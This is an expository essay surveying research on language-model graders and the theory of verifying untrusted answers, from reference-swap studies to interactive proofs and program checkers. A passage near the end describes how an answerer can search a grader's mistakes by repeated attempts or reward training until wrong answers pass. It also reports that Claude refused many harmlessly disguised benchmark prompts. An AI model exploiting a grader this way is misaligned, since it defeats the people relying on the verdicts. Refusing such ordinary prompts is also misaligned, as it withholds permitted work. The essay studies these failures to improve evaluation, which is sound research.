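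Asking the model would not have helped either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is how people add but not what the tracing had found. The tracing itself gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are from the successful cases. It also doesn't explain how the model's attention patterns are computed.

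These experiments all test answers that a network gives without writing out intermediate steps. When a model writes out a long addition digit by digit, stored rules still produce each step, but each step is usually much simpler than the whole sum.

### How much a procedure compresses

A trained network may contain both a table and a procedure, as the schoolbook method of addition does. That method needs a table of the 100 sums of two digits, which takes about 430 bits, and a rule for carrying. A direct list of the sums of all pairs of numbers below 100 is longer, at about 76,000 bits, and stops at 99 + 99, while the schoolbook method also works for larger numbers.

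Any program that answers a finite set of questions is a compressed form of the table of their answers. A poor compression might drop a few redundant entries, while a good one, like the trigonometric method, replaces thousands of entries with a formula. The rules in Llama3-8B and the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku fall somewhere between. Compression also matters in the measurements of Morris and colleagues, where a network that predicts the digits of $2^{100}$ counts as having stored them only if the reference model can't do arithmetic.

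It is more useful to ask how many correct answers a network gives per stored bit, and how far those answers extend beyond the training examples. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on 3,831 pairs and answered all 12,769 correctly. Its inputs go no higher than 112, so a table could replace it without changing any answer, and one could tell the two apart only by inspecting the network's internals or its training data.

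Compression also affects which errors a grader makes. A grader that stores a plain table has to guess when an entry is missing. One that uses a sound general method is right on new questions for the same reason as on old ones. A grader that relies on a bag of heuristics is harder to predict, because its failures need not follow any boundary a user could state. Accuracy on one set of sums is evidence of accuracy on the next if both sets are drawn the same way, but much weaker evidence if the new sums differ.

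### Changing a familiar question

Outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's weights, so many researchers test for recall by changing the questions. Exam answers take little storage. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so the answers to two years of it, 60 problems in all, take about 600 bits. The capacity measurements cannot rule out that a model has simply stored them.

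These tests change the question because a learned procedure should still work on the new version, while a stored answer would not. Changing a question without making it harder is difficult. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reviews several attempts, many of which alter the numbers or wording of school mathematics problems. In one, accuracy fell by as much as 51.55% when the numbers changed. Others retested models on new problems, to control for benchmark questions that had leaked into training data, and attributed part of the drop to memorisation. The rest may come from harder arithmetic.

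*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) changed the rules of problems while keeping their numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, 2 + 3 × 4 is 14, because multiplication comes first. The altered problems stated that addition and subtraction came first, which makes the answer 20. On a set of such contrary-to-fact questions, a model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and one with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. On the reordered arithmetic, the larger problem was that the model used the old rule instead of the new one. The study describes this as reciting instead of reasoning, but the model recited a rule, which it may have applied flawlessly. The test shows that a stored procedure can override an instruction, which is a serious fault in a grader that has to follow an unusual marking scheme, but it isn't evidence that the model had stored answers.

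Both models are small by current standards. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight more recent models, including some that write out long reasoning, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. It disguised the text in 13 ways that leave the mathematics unchanged, including ciphers and reversed text. The leading commercial models mostly handled the disguises, except that Claude refused many of the disguised prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the disguises, and up to 100% on particular ones.

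Both results provide little evidence about recall, because the disguises mainly test reading. A model that cannot decipher a question will fail whether it would have solved the problem or remembered the answer. A model that can decipher the question recovers the original wording and can then use a stored answer as before. A second experiment in the same study may be more informative. When the open models solved several unrelated problems one after another in a single session, their accuracy fell on the later ones. Earlier work should have little effect on plain retrieval of stored answers, so the decline suggests that these models were at least partly computing, though retrieval could also become less reliable in a long text.

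*MemoReason* (2026) comes closer to holding difficulty fixed. It tests how well models reason about a supplied document. People wrote templates that produce a factual and a fictitious version of each document, which require the same reasoning steps and differ only in names, numbers or dates. Accuracy was lower on the fictitious versions, by up to 15.7%. The wrong answers were rarely the true facts from the original document, so the models were not just repeating what they remembered. The study doesn't establish what about familiar material helped them reason. The templates can generate new fictitious versions at any time, so later models can be tested on versions they didn't see in training.

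Comparing common with rare cases is another way to look for stored answers, and it works even when nobody knows which questions leaked into the training data. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) tests models on four tasks (applied mathematics, calculating with formulas, counting and capitalising words). It replaces common items with rare ones or common formats with unusual ones, one change at a time, and asks for answers both with and without written steps. Rarity alone should not hurt a model that relies on a general procedure. But rare items often differ in other ways too. For instance, an unusual word may take more tokens to write, which makes its letters harder to count.

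Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments varied only how often facts appeared. The invented birthdays were equally arbitrary, so none was harder than another, yet the networks stored less per weight when the facts appeared less often. Rarity therefore reduces how much a network stores of the facts it can only look up. An expert's question about an obscure result depends on this kind of fact, so a model's many correct answers to common questions are weak evidence that it knows the answer to the expert's.

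## Studies of language models as graders

Many graders receive a question, a proposed answer and a *reference answer*, with instructions that define "correct" as agreeing with the reference. A reference applies to only one question, as a witness does, but the grader is supposed to accept it without checking it, as a machine accepts advice. Comparing short factual answers takes almost no computation and no knowledge of the subject, so if the verdicts still depend on facts in the weights, those facts are influencing a task that doesn't need them.

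### References that contradict the weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had thirteen language models grade answers against them. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three public collections of factual questions and 452 from a fourth, FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers go out of date. Each question had two references, the original and the substitute, and two candidate answers, each a full sentence that agreed with one of the references. For a question asking how many campuses the University of California has, the original reference was 10 and the substitute was 126. Against the substitute, the sentence giving 126 counts as correct and the one giving 10 as incorrect.

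A *random* substitute was another answer of the same type from the same collection, such as a different person's name. A *plausible* substitute was a wrong but believable answer that GPT-5 wrote. Lee and colleagues kept only substitutes that all thirteen graders had identified as wrong.

Every grader scored at least 92% against the original references when the alternative was random. Most scores fell sharply against the random substitutes. On a collection of science questions, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B from 96.0% to 36.2%. Plausible substitutes lowered scores less, and GPT-4o still scored 77.1% against those. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection. Larger models did not always lose less, and on one collection a Qwen-2.5 model with 32 billion weights lost more than the version with 7 billion.

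The averages combine several different behaviours. A grader that ignored the reference and used only its own knowledge would score 0%, because it would accept the true answer and reject the candidate that repeats the substitute. The table shows the results for random substitutes on the science questions.

| Grader | Accepted the candidate that repeats the wrong reference | Accepted the true answer |
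|---|---|---|
| Ideal, by the instructions | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47% | 77% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 8% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, as one would expect if it accepted only answers that agreed with both the reference and its stored knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer three times out of four, against its instructions. The small reasoning model accepted most answers that agreed with either the reference or its stored knowledge.

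Two further results link the failures to how strongly the weights encode information. Graders did worse when the substitute was a famous person, such as "Dwayne Johnson" as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was an obscure one. They also did worse on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, for which training data give less consistent answers.

Lee and colleagues also ran a control on questions where the grader's own answer differed from the original reference, using that answer as the substitute. Accuracy against the two references was nearly equal. They conclude that graders can carry out the procedure when the reference agrees with their knowledge. But the original reference disagreed with the grader's answers on these questions, so disagreement alone is not enough to lower a grader's accuracy. The grader probably had weak knowledge on these questions, or could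 recognise the original answer as true once it saw it.

Changing the instructions helped only partly. When the prompt told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, its loss on the science questions fell from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to write out its reasoning first reduced the loss for plausible substitutes on all four collections but raised the loss for random substitutes on the science questions to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which written reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the reasoning appealed to outside knowledge. In one, the reference named Bing Russell, an actor, as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the candidate that matched the reference as incorrect.

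Training a model to reason worked better than asking for reasoning, at least in a larger model. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while the reasoning version lost 13.8. With 4 billion weights, the ordinary version lost 44.3 points and the reasoning version lost 40.0.

Style is the easiest rival explanation to set aside, because GPT-4o wrote all the candidates as similar plain sentences. Recall is the best supported, but the experiment can't distinguish recall of a general fact from recall of a stored test item, since all four collections are public and the graders may have seen these questions with their answers. A more charitable explanation is that a grader treats an absurd reference as a clerical error and corrects it, as a teacher might. That would be a failure to follow instructions, but the weights would still have to contain the right answer.

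### Grading what one cannot answer

Without a reference answer, the grader has to determine whether the answer is right. For a yes-or-no question this is the same task as answering, because anyone who can tell whether "yes" is correct can answer the question. With more possible answers, the two tasks differ. A perfect grader could solve any AIME problem by grading all thousand possible answers. A grader that accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones would accept about ten wrong answers per problem, so it could not solve the problem this way, but it would score about 99.5% on a test with one right and one wrong answer per question.

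In 2025, researchers measured how closely the two abilities go together in practice. They took a public set of conversational questions, corrected its faulty reference answers by hand, and added 160 new questions on business and finance with expert-written references. Human annotators judged the correctness of 1,200 model responses. Five language models then graded the responses with no reference, with a reference the grader had written itself, and with the human reference. The researchers measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

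The researchers then split the results by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself. The graders worked in two formats, judging one response at a time or choosing the better of two. These are the figures for three of the graders in one format:

| Grader | Its own answer | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
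| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Phi 4 agreed with the annotators no more often than chance on questions it could not answer. In the other format, GPT-4o's agreement without a reference was 0.46 when its own answer was right and 0.16 when it was wrong. However, the margins of error there were wide, and one weaker model showed almost no gap.

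The graders lacked the answers to the failed questions. Those questions don't appear to be harder to grade in themselves, because the graders did nearly as well on them when given a human reference (last column). The results don't establish how the graders got the answers they did have, since a model may recall a definition or work through a calculation. The finance questions were new, so stored test items are unlikely to explain that half of the data.

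Graders were also more likely to accept wrong responses that they had produced themselves. Either a familiar style or a shared mistake could cause this. If the weights contain a false claim about annuities, that claim can produce both the wrong response and the verdict that accepts it. A model's own wrong responses always have both the familiar style and the shared mistake, so this comparison cannot separate the two causes.

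References with deliberate errors made the graders reject many correct responses, whereas unrelated references did not. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that graders follow a plausible wrong reference more readily than an absurd one. GPT-4o occasionally overruled a wrong reference. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and retirement accounts, and GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted the correct response. Overruling the reference counts as a failure in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but it is useful here because the aim was to find out which responses were true.

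The link between answering and grading matters most when the graded model is as good as the grader. Developers often try to correct a grader's errors by having people label a small sample. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

A small example makes the limit plausible. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 5 wrong, and the grader would get 5 different ones wrong. The grader then marks 10 answers as incorrect, but 5 of them are correct. Before grading, the variance of a single answer's correctness is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. After grading, only the 10 marked answers are uncertain, each with variance 0.25, so the average variance is $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$. The number of labels needed for a given precision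 is proportional to the variance, so the grader reduces it by about 47%. If the grader got the same questions wrong as the model, it would mark all 100 answers as correct and would not reduce the number of labels needed.

### With and without the key

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a reference answer helps a language model grade answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. It pairs each of 1,000 problems from 41 public sources with one correct and one incorrect model answer, both checked by human annotators, so guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-32B graded 95.8% of the answers correctly with the reference and 78.9% without it. Most other models lost between 5 and 19 percentage points without the reference. The smallest, with a billion weights, scored about 44% either way.

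Without references, Qwen3-235B scored 80.15% and Qwen3-4B scored 74.4%, a gap of less than six points, although the larger model has nearly sixty times as many weights. This is some evidence that the graders weren't mainly recalling obscure facts, since extra storage should help more with that. They may still have memorized test items, because the problems were public and exam answers take little storage.

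Yan and colleagues also tested reward models, which give a response a numerical score and usually see no reference. One of these models picked the preferred response 93.3% of the time on an established benchmark of human preferences, but picked the correct answer only 63.5% of the time in their tests. The subject matter may explain some of the gap, but one would expect such a gap from a model that had learned what good answers look like. A reward model specialised in mathematics reached 78.0%.

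Even with a reference answer, graders sometimes made mistakes when an answer listed the right values in a different order, or when an algebraic expression was equivalent to the reference but not simplified. In such cases the grader has to do some mathematics, and stored answers to the question help little. A conventional program that compares mathematical expressions scored 67% overall, partly because it cannot handle answers in words.

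*VerifyBench-Hard* contains 1,000 cases on which five strong graders had split three to two. Low scores on it need careful interpretation, because at least two of the five graders were wrong on every case and their original verdicts could not average more than 60%. Also, 709 of the 1,000 answers are incorrect, so a grader that always rejects would score 70.9%, well above the 54.7% of Llama-3.3-70B. The highest score was 87.9%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 86.6%, and DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, scored 79.7%. On the ordinary set the two were within half a point of each other, so longer reasoning helped mostly on the disputed cases. Computation explains this pattern more easily than recall does.

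### Correct answers that the key omits

A reference can also be true but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied open-ended factual questions whose references are lists of accepted answers. It found 26 answers that were marked wrong under these lists but that human fact-checkers judged correct. Graders given only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.291 and 0.339 out of 1. Graders that also received facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them average scores between 0.645 and 0.780. In a larger set of 624 answers, a grader that worked from references accepted 5 answers it should have rejected and rejected 66 it should have accepted, mostly where the references were incomplete.

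Feng and colleagues' graders relied too much on the reference, which seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' result. Both results are possible if some graders accept an answer only when it agrees with both the reference and their stored knowledge. Such a grader would reject a correct answer that is missing from the reference list, and would also reject an answer that matches an absurd reference. GPT-4o behaved this way in the swapped-reference experiment, but Feng and colleagues used different models, so this explanation is a conjecture.

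Their own grader keeps the sources of a verdict apart. An LLM call turns Wikipedia passages into a short note about the question, without seeing the answer, so the answer cannot influence the evidence. The grader then fills in a form with separate entries for whether the answer matches the reference, whether the note supports it, and whether the model's own knowledge supports it. A program computes the score. A match with the reference normally gets full marks. Otherwise the note decides, and the grader's own knowledge counts only if the answer differs from the reference and the note is silent. Even then, support from the model's knowledge alone earns 0.75. (A false statement about the thing asked lowers the score in all cases, and a tenth of the final score comes from an overall estimate by the grader.)

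Feng and colleagues settled on the design before testing it on 998 new answers, of which people labelled 400. Its error rate, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. None of those eight had access to retrieved facts, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the form and how much from Wikipedia. The questions were also old trivia, and the grader's weights probably contained many of the answers. The form is also useful for counting the verdicts that rest on the weights alone.

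### Checking solutions to puzzles

For some questions, the proposed answer is itself the witness needed to check it. For example, a short program can check without error a plan for rearranging a stack of blocks. It makes each move in turn from the initial arrangement, confirms that the rules allow it, and compares the final arrangement with the goal. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the length of the plan.

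*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that language models were poor at checking solutions to planning and reasoning puzzles, even though an efficient algorithm for the task exists. Training may not have taught the models that algorithm. If a grader does well on familiar factual questions and badly on easily checked plans, it probably does not use a general checking procedure to reach its good verdicts.

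Another possible explanation is the length of the plan. If a model simulates a 40-move plan and gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets the whole simulation right only $0.99^{40} \approx 67\%$ of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 96% of the time. A model can thus have the right procedure and still check long plans poorly, and a modest gain in accuracy per step makes it a good checker. Plotting accuracy against plan length can distinguish this from lacking a procedure, because errors that accumulate step by step produce a smooth decline from nearly perfect scores on short plans.

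The result dates from early 2024, before models trained to write out long reasoning became common, so it is a poor guide to the models of 2026. Longer reasoning gives a model room to simulate every move. The gains of reasoning models on disputed cases in *VerifyBench-Hard* also suggest that longer reasoning helps, though comparing an answer with a reference is a much shorter task than simulating a plan. A current model that can run code can also write a checking program and report its output. The verdict on a plan then depends on whether the program is right, not on stored answers to particular puzzles.

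### Designs that separate the explanations

A language model without a reference answer may grade correctly by recalling a fact, computing a check, preferring answers that look right, or having memorized the test item. Tests on existing benchmarks don't distinguish between these. New questions can separate them if each comes with one correct and one incorrect answer, so that guessing scores 50%.

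| Questions | If graders recall facts | If they compute a check | If they judge by style | If they stored the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, about old and well-documented facts | High | Chance | Perhaps above chance | Chance |
| New, with answers that take work to derive | Chance | High | Perhaps above chance | Chance |
| New, about events after training ended | Chance | Chance | Perhaps above chance | Chance |
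| Published, with all answers rewritten in one style | High on facts | High on derivable answers | Chance | High |

Questions about events after training are the most informative control, because the weights cannot contain the answers and nobody could derive them. Any score above chance must come from the way the answers are written or from guessing the more likely outcome. A question about the exact margin of an election is therefore better than one about whether a popular incumbent won, which is easy to guess. The control also requires that the grader have no access to a search engine. It can be hard to know when training ended, since a developer may go on training a model after its first release.

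The same questions could help settle why graders depart from the reference, which Lee and colleagues left open. An invented reference about an event after training conflicts with nothing in the weights. If graders follow these references but not ones that replace well-known facts, stored knowledge is the cause. If they depart from both equally often, they are bad at following instructions. The low losses on quickly changing facts in FreshQA suggest the first explanation, but many of those facts may have had an earlier answer in the training data.

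Such tests need a fair number of questions. On 100 independent verdicts, a grader that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score of 57% would not show that a grader does better than guessing. With 400 verdicts, the range narrows to between 45% and 55%.

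## What can be guaranteed about a trained grader

A test estimates how often a grader is right on questions like those in the test. Someone who has to act on a single verdict needs more than that, especially if the answer's author benefits from its acceptance. Complexity theorists have proved stronger guarantees for *interactive proofs*, in which a program called the verifier questions a more powerful, untrusted party called the prover.

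Such a system must meet two conditions. Completeness requires that for every true claim, some prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness requires that for every false claim, no prover gets it to accept with probability above 1/3. The probabilities come from the verifier's own coin flips, so repeating the check reduces the error. If the verifier always accepts true claims, requiring twenty acceptances in a row limits the chance of accepting a false claim to $3^{-20}$, about one in 3.5 billion.

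### A trained network as the verifier

A trained network that takes the verifier's place is one particular circuit $C$, so theorems that cover every circuit of a given size also cover $C$ if it has that size. For example, if a cipher resists all circuits of up to $2^{80}$ gates, no network that fits into that many gates can break it, regardless of its training. Anyone who has the weights can also rerun $C$ on an exchange and confirm which verdict it gives.

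Theorems about interactive proofs state that a suitable verifier exists, and the verifier in the proof follows a procedure that somebody has written down and analysed. The theorems apply to a trained grader $C$ only if $C$ carries out such a procedure on every input. Soundness requires $C$ to reject every false claim whatever text accompanies it, and there are $2^{1000}$ texts of 1,000 bits, too many to test. Analysing the circuit is no easier in general, because even deciding whether a circuit accepts at least one input is as hard as satisfiability.

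Running a trained grader repeatedly does little to reduce its errors. A measured error rate of 1% is the fraction of questions the grader gets wrong, whereas the 1/3 in the definition of soundness bounds the probability of error over coin flips on a single question. A deterministic network that gets a question wrong will get it wrong on every run. If the network samples its reasoning, its verdicts may vary, but a false fact in the weights affects every sample.

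### An answerer that searches for mistakes

The grader in the earlier example accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, so it scores 99.5% on a test with equal numbers of both. An answerer with a copy of this grader knows the right answer to half of its questions. For the rest, it can produce only plausible wrong answers, so it tries them on the grader one after another and submits the first one accepted. If the grader's mistakes on wrong answers are independent, it accepts at least one of $k$ wrong answers with probability $1 - 0.99^k$.

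| Attempts per unknown question | Unknown questions where a wrong answer gets through | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 49% |

The grader is the same in every row, and so is its error rate on a randomly drawn wrong answer. A grader that accepts only one wrong answer in 10,000 raises the number of attempts in the last row from 300 to about 30,000, which a fast answerer can still afford. (In an interactive proof, each extra round cuts a cheat's chance by a constant factor.)

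A real grader's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If a grader with a 1% average error rate accepted any answer on 1% of the questions and made no mistakes on the rest, trying more answers to a given question would not help, but someone who could choose the questions would succeed every time. An answerer may also search for mistakes far better than at random. Training a model with a grader's verdicts as its reward is one such search. Graders are also more likely to accept wrong responses that they produced themselves, so an answerer related to the grader may find its mistakes quickly.

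Debate is one proposal for making the search harder. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested that two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Their theoretical argument uses a game on a logical formula whose variables alternate between "there exists" and "for all". One debater sets the "there exists" variables, the other sets the "for all" variables, and the judge only has to evaluate the formula at the end. If both play as well as possible, the debater with the correct answer wins. A judge with little computing power can therefore settle any problem solvable with polynomial memory, including every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

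The argument needs a judge that evaluates every final position correctly. For example, a game might have twenty variables, ten for each debater, and a formula that no assignment satisfies. There are 1,048,576 final positions, and a perfect judge would rule against the dishonest debater in all of them. If she decides her ten values in advance, the game can end in only 1,024 positions, whatever her opponent does. She therefore wins if the judge errs on exactly those positions, which are under 0.1% of the total. If she could set all twenty values herself, she would need only one mistake, so the opponent does provide protection here. That protection is weaker when the false claim is nearly true, because she may then need the judge to err on only one position.

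### Checking advice instead of trusting it

The definition of P/poly assumes that the advice is correct. Lee and Hoban (2015), in *Bounds on the power of proofs and advice in general physical theories*, point out that a real provider could be deceptive, and that the machine would then have to verify the advice. Trained weights also have to be verified, because they can be wrong even when no one intends to deceive.

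Goldreich and Meir (2014), in *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly*, restrict advice to strings that a program can verify, even if none can compute them quickly. The basic class of this kind is ONP, "oblivious NP", which Lance Fortnow, Rahul Santhanam and Ryan Williams introduced in 2009. A language $L$ is in ONP if there is a polynomial-time checker $V$ such that

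$$\forall n\ \exists w_n\ \forall x \in L \text{ of length } n:\ V(x, w_n) = 1,$$

$$\forall x \notin L\ \ \forall w:\ V(x, w) = 0.$$

Like advice, the string $w_n$, an *oblivious witness*, must work for every true claim of length $n$. But no string can make $V$ accept a false claim.

*Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich, 2025) gives a natural example, the problem of deciding whether an $n \times m$ grid can be coloured with $c$ colours so that no square is monochromatic. The input gives $n$, $m$ and $c$ as strings of ones, so fewer than 5,000 inputs are 100 symbols long. The oblivious witness is a file with one valid colouring for each grid that has one. The checker looks up the grid's colouring and inspects every square. A corrupt file can make it reject a colourable grid but not accept an uncolourable one. Nobody knows a fast way to decide the question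 without the file.

The file supports only "yes". Aaronson had earlier defined a class, YP, in which the advice supports both verdicts. It uses two polynomial-time programs, a tester $A$ and a decider $B$. For each length $n$ there must be a string $y_n$ that passes the test on every input, so $A(x, y_n) = 1$ for all $x$ of length $n$. And for any string $y$ at all,

$$A(x, y) = 1 \implies B(x, y) = L(x).$$

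In YP ("Yoda Polynomial-Time"), bad advice can make the machine refuse to answer, but never answer wrongly. A language is in YP exactly when both it and its complement are in ONP, as Aaronson and Drucker (2010) note in *A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice*. YP lies inside $\mathsf{NP} \cap \mathsf{coNP}$, which contains only decidable languages. UHALT is undecidable, so it is not in YP, and more generally no machine can check uncomputable bits in this way.

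### Yes with evidence, no without

A satisfiability grader can supply evidence for every "yes", because self-reduction turns it into a program that finds a satisfying assignment. Goldreich and Meir use this to show that ONP (oblivious NP) equals NP exactly when NP is contained in P/poly. If small circuits for satisfiability exist, one circuit can serve as the witness for all satisfiable formulas of a given length. The checker uses it to find an assignment and accepts only if that assignment satisfies the formula.

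A grader's "no" cannot be checked by testing an assignment, because a grader that wrongly rejects a formula does not produce one. If some other polynomial-time test could validate the "no" verdicts as well, satisfiability would be in YP, and NP would equal coNP, which few theorists expect.

For the divisor problem, a complete factorisation can prove either verdict, and a conventional program can check it. If a grader is right about every bound, a user can find the factorisation by binary search, repeated for each factor. This takes hundreds of gradings instead of one. If the grader errs along the way, the factorisation fails the check and the user learns that something is wrong. So if polynomial-length advice for the divisor problem exists, the problem is in YP, and users don't have to trust a grader that uses the advice.

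Problems with very few false claims fall between these cases. Goldreich and Meir ask whether every NP problem with only polynomially many no-instances at each length has an oblivious witness, and the question remains open. Ordinary advice could list the no-instances, but a checker cannot rely on the list being right, and a file with separate evidence for each of the nearly $2^n$ true claims would be far too long. Gajulapalli and colleagues prove a partial result for cases in which a uniform description covers the no-instances without adding too many other inputs.

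The class $\mathsf{O_2P}$ models untrusted advice from rivals. A "yes" prover and a "no" prover each submit one string, knowing only the length of the claim. For each length there must be a "yes" string that wins on every true claim whatever the rival submits, and a "no" string that does the same on every false claim. The class is inside P/poly, yet for every exponent $k$ it contains an explicit problem that circuits of size $n^k$ cannot solve. So if a grader's number of weights grows as a fixed power of the input length, the grader is too small for some problems that a verifier could decide from two rival strings without trusting either.

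With interaction, a prover could in principle certify a whole circuit before any question arrives. Goldreich and Meir show that this works for every problem in P/poly that has an interactive proof. The prover sends the circuit for length $n$ and then convinces the verifier that it is correct on all $2^n$ inputs. For a trained grader, that claim is almost certainly false, since a single mistake disproves it. The proof would also need a formal definition of the right verdict, which exists for divisor claims but not for essays.

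### Program checkers

In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan asked how to check a program's answer to one question without proving the program correct. Their *program checker* receives a question $x$ and may run the program $P$ on $x$ and on any other questions it likes. It must satisfy two conditions:

- If $P$ is right on every input, the checker approves with high probability.
- If $P$ is wrong on $x$, the checker reports a fault with high probability.

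If $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject. The checker must also do less work than solving the problem from scratch, or it would be pointless.

Their best-known example is graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines can be made identical by relabelling the points. Suppose $P$ outputs that graphs $G$ and $H$ are different. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and runs $P$ to test whether the result is the same as $G$. If $G$ and $H$ differ, a correct program's answer always matches the secret choice. If they are the same, the shuffled graph gives no information about which one was picked, so $P$ matches the choice with probability at most one half. After twenty rounds, a wrong "different" goes undetected with probability at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. If $P$ instead outputs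 that the graphs are the same, the checker uses $P$ to find the relabelling point by point and tests it directly.

A "no" can be checkable even when nobody can write down a short proof of it. Checking generally relies on the program being checked, $P$, being a fixed function whose answers do not depend on earlier questions. A network with fixed weights fits this assumption well if it runs without randomness and treats each question separately. The harder requirement is that the problem's questions be related in a known way, as a formula is to its simplifications or a graph to its shuffled copies. Nobody knows whether satisfiability has such a checker for its "no" verdicts, and it is hard to say what a checker for essay quality would consist of.

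Partial guarantees are still useful. If a grader accepts both "$43 \times 37 = 1591$" and "1591 is prime", a program can detect that at least one verdict is wrong without knowing which. Passing this check proves much less, since a grader that rejects everything also passes.

### Test sets that no bad grader passes

A test set is a list of questions with their correct verdicts. Aaronson and Drucker studied a similar object to understand quantum advice, but their central lemma does not require quantum theory. Let $S$ be a finite set of yes-or-no functions on $n$-bit inputs, such as all the functions a given architecture can compute with some weight file. A *certificate* is a list of inputs with the required outputs, and it isolates a function if that function is the only one in $S$ that matches the whole list.

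A short certificate cannot always isolate the correct function $f^*$, so a grader can pass the test and still make exactly one mistake. For example, suppose $f^*$ rejects every input, and $S$ also contains, for each input $y$, a function $f_y$ that accepts only $y$. Each $f_y$ differs from $f^*$ only on $y$, so a test must include all $2^n$ inputs to rule out every $f_y$.

Each faulty function, however, has a certificate with a single entry, "accepts $y$". The majority vote of any three different faulty functions is $f^*$, because no two of them err on the same input. The *majority-certificates lemma* generalises this. For any $S$ and any $f^*$ in $S$, there are on the order of $n$ functions in $S$ whose majority vote equals $f^*$ on every input, and each has a certificate with on the order of $\log|S|$ entries that isolates it.

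The proof first shows that, for any distribution of inputs, some function with a short certificate agrees with $f^*$ on at least 90% of them. Draw $t$ inputs from the distribution and require the correct output on each. A function that errs on more than 10% of the distribution passes with probability below $0.9^t$, so if

$$t \ge \log_{10/9}|S|,$$

some choice of inputs eliminates all such functions at once. Then extra entries, each of which at least halves the set of surviving functions, reduce it to one. A theorem from game theory, the minimax theorem, turns this into a single random way of choosing certificates that is right with probability 0.9 on *every* input. The majority of enough independent choices errs on any given input with probability below $2^{-n}$, so, as in Adleman's theorem, some fixed choice is right on all of them.

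For the 7-billion-weight file, $\log_2|S|$ is at most $1.12 \times 10^{11}$, and the recipe gives certificates of up to about 850 billion entries. An ordinary test needs far fewer questions. If a grader makes no mistakes on 3,000 questions freshly drawn from some distribution, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that distribution is below 0.1%, whatever the size of the network.

The 3,000 questions assess one grader, fixed before the questions were drawn. The lemma's certificates, however, have to rule out every other function that a weight file could compute, including one whose weights store only the test. A file with room for a billion labels can pass a leaked test of a million questions and be useless on any others.

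The lemma proves that the certificates exist but gives no efficient way to find them, so it is not a practical method for building tests. The extra entries record the isolated function's outputs, which may be wrong, as in the entry "accepts $y$" above. Part of the test therefore identifies a particular imperfect grader instead of measuring quality.

Still, the lemma lets a user leave the heavy computation to untrusted programs. Aaronson and Drucker describe a small circuit that contains the certificates and consults several such programs. It first runs each program on its certificate and returns "FAIL" if any output differs from the certificate. Otherwise it returns the majority verdict, which is then correct on every input. The user relies only on the certificates and the fact that each program computes some function in $S$.

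### Algorithm, body of answers or oracle

How much of this applies to a given grader depends partly on how one defines the grader. One can define it as an algorithm that includes its training. By the pipeline argument, a grader trained on generated data is then subject to the limits on uniform algorithms. The advantage of this definition is that it counts all the work. A verdict that takes a second may depend on a month of computing, and a comparison that omits the month makes the grader look more efficient than it is. But someone who has only the weights cannot rerun the training, and human labels may record work that no one could repeat. The definition also does not make any verdict more trustworthy, since a program can run exactly as written and be wrong.

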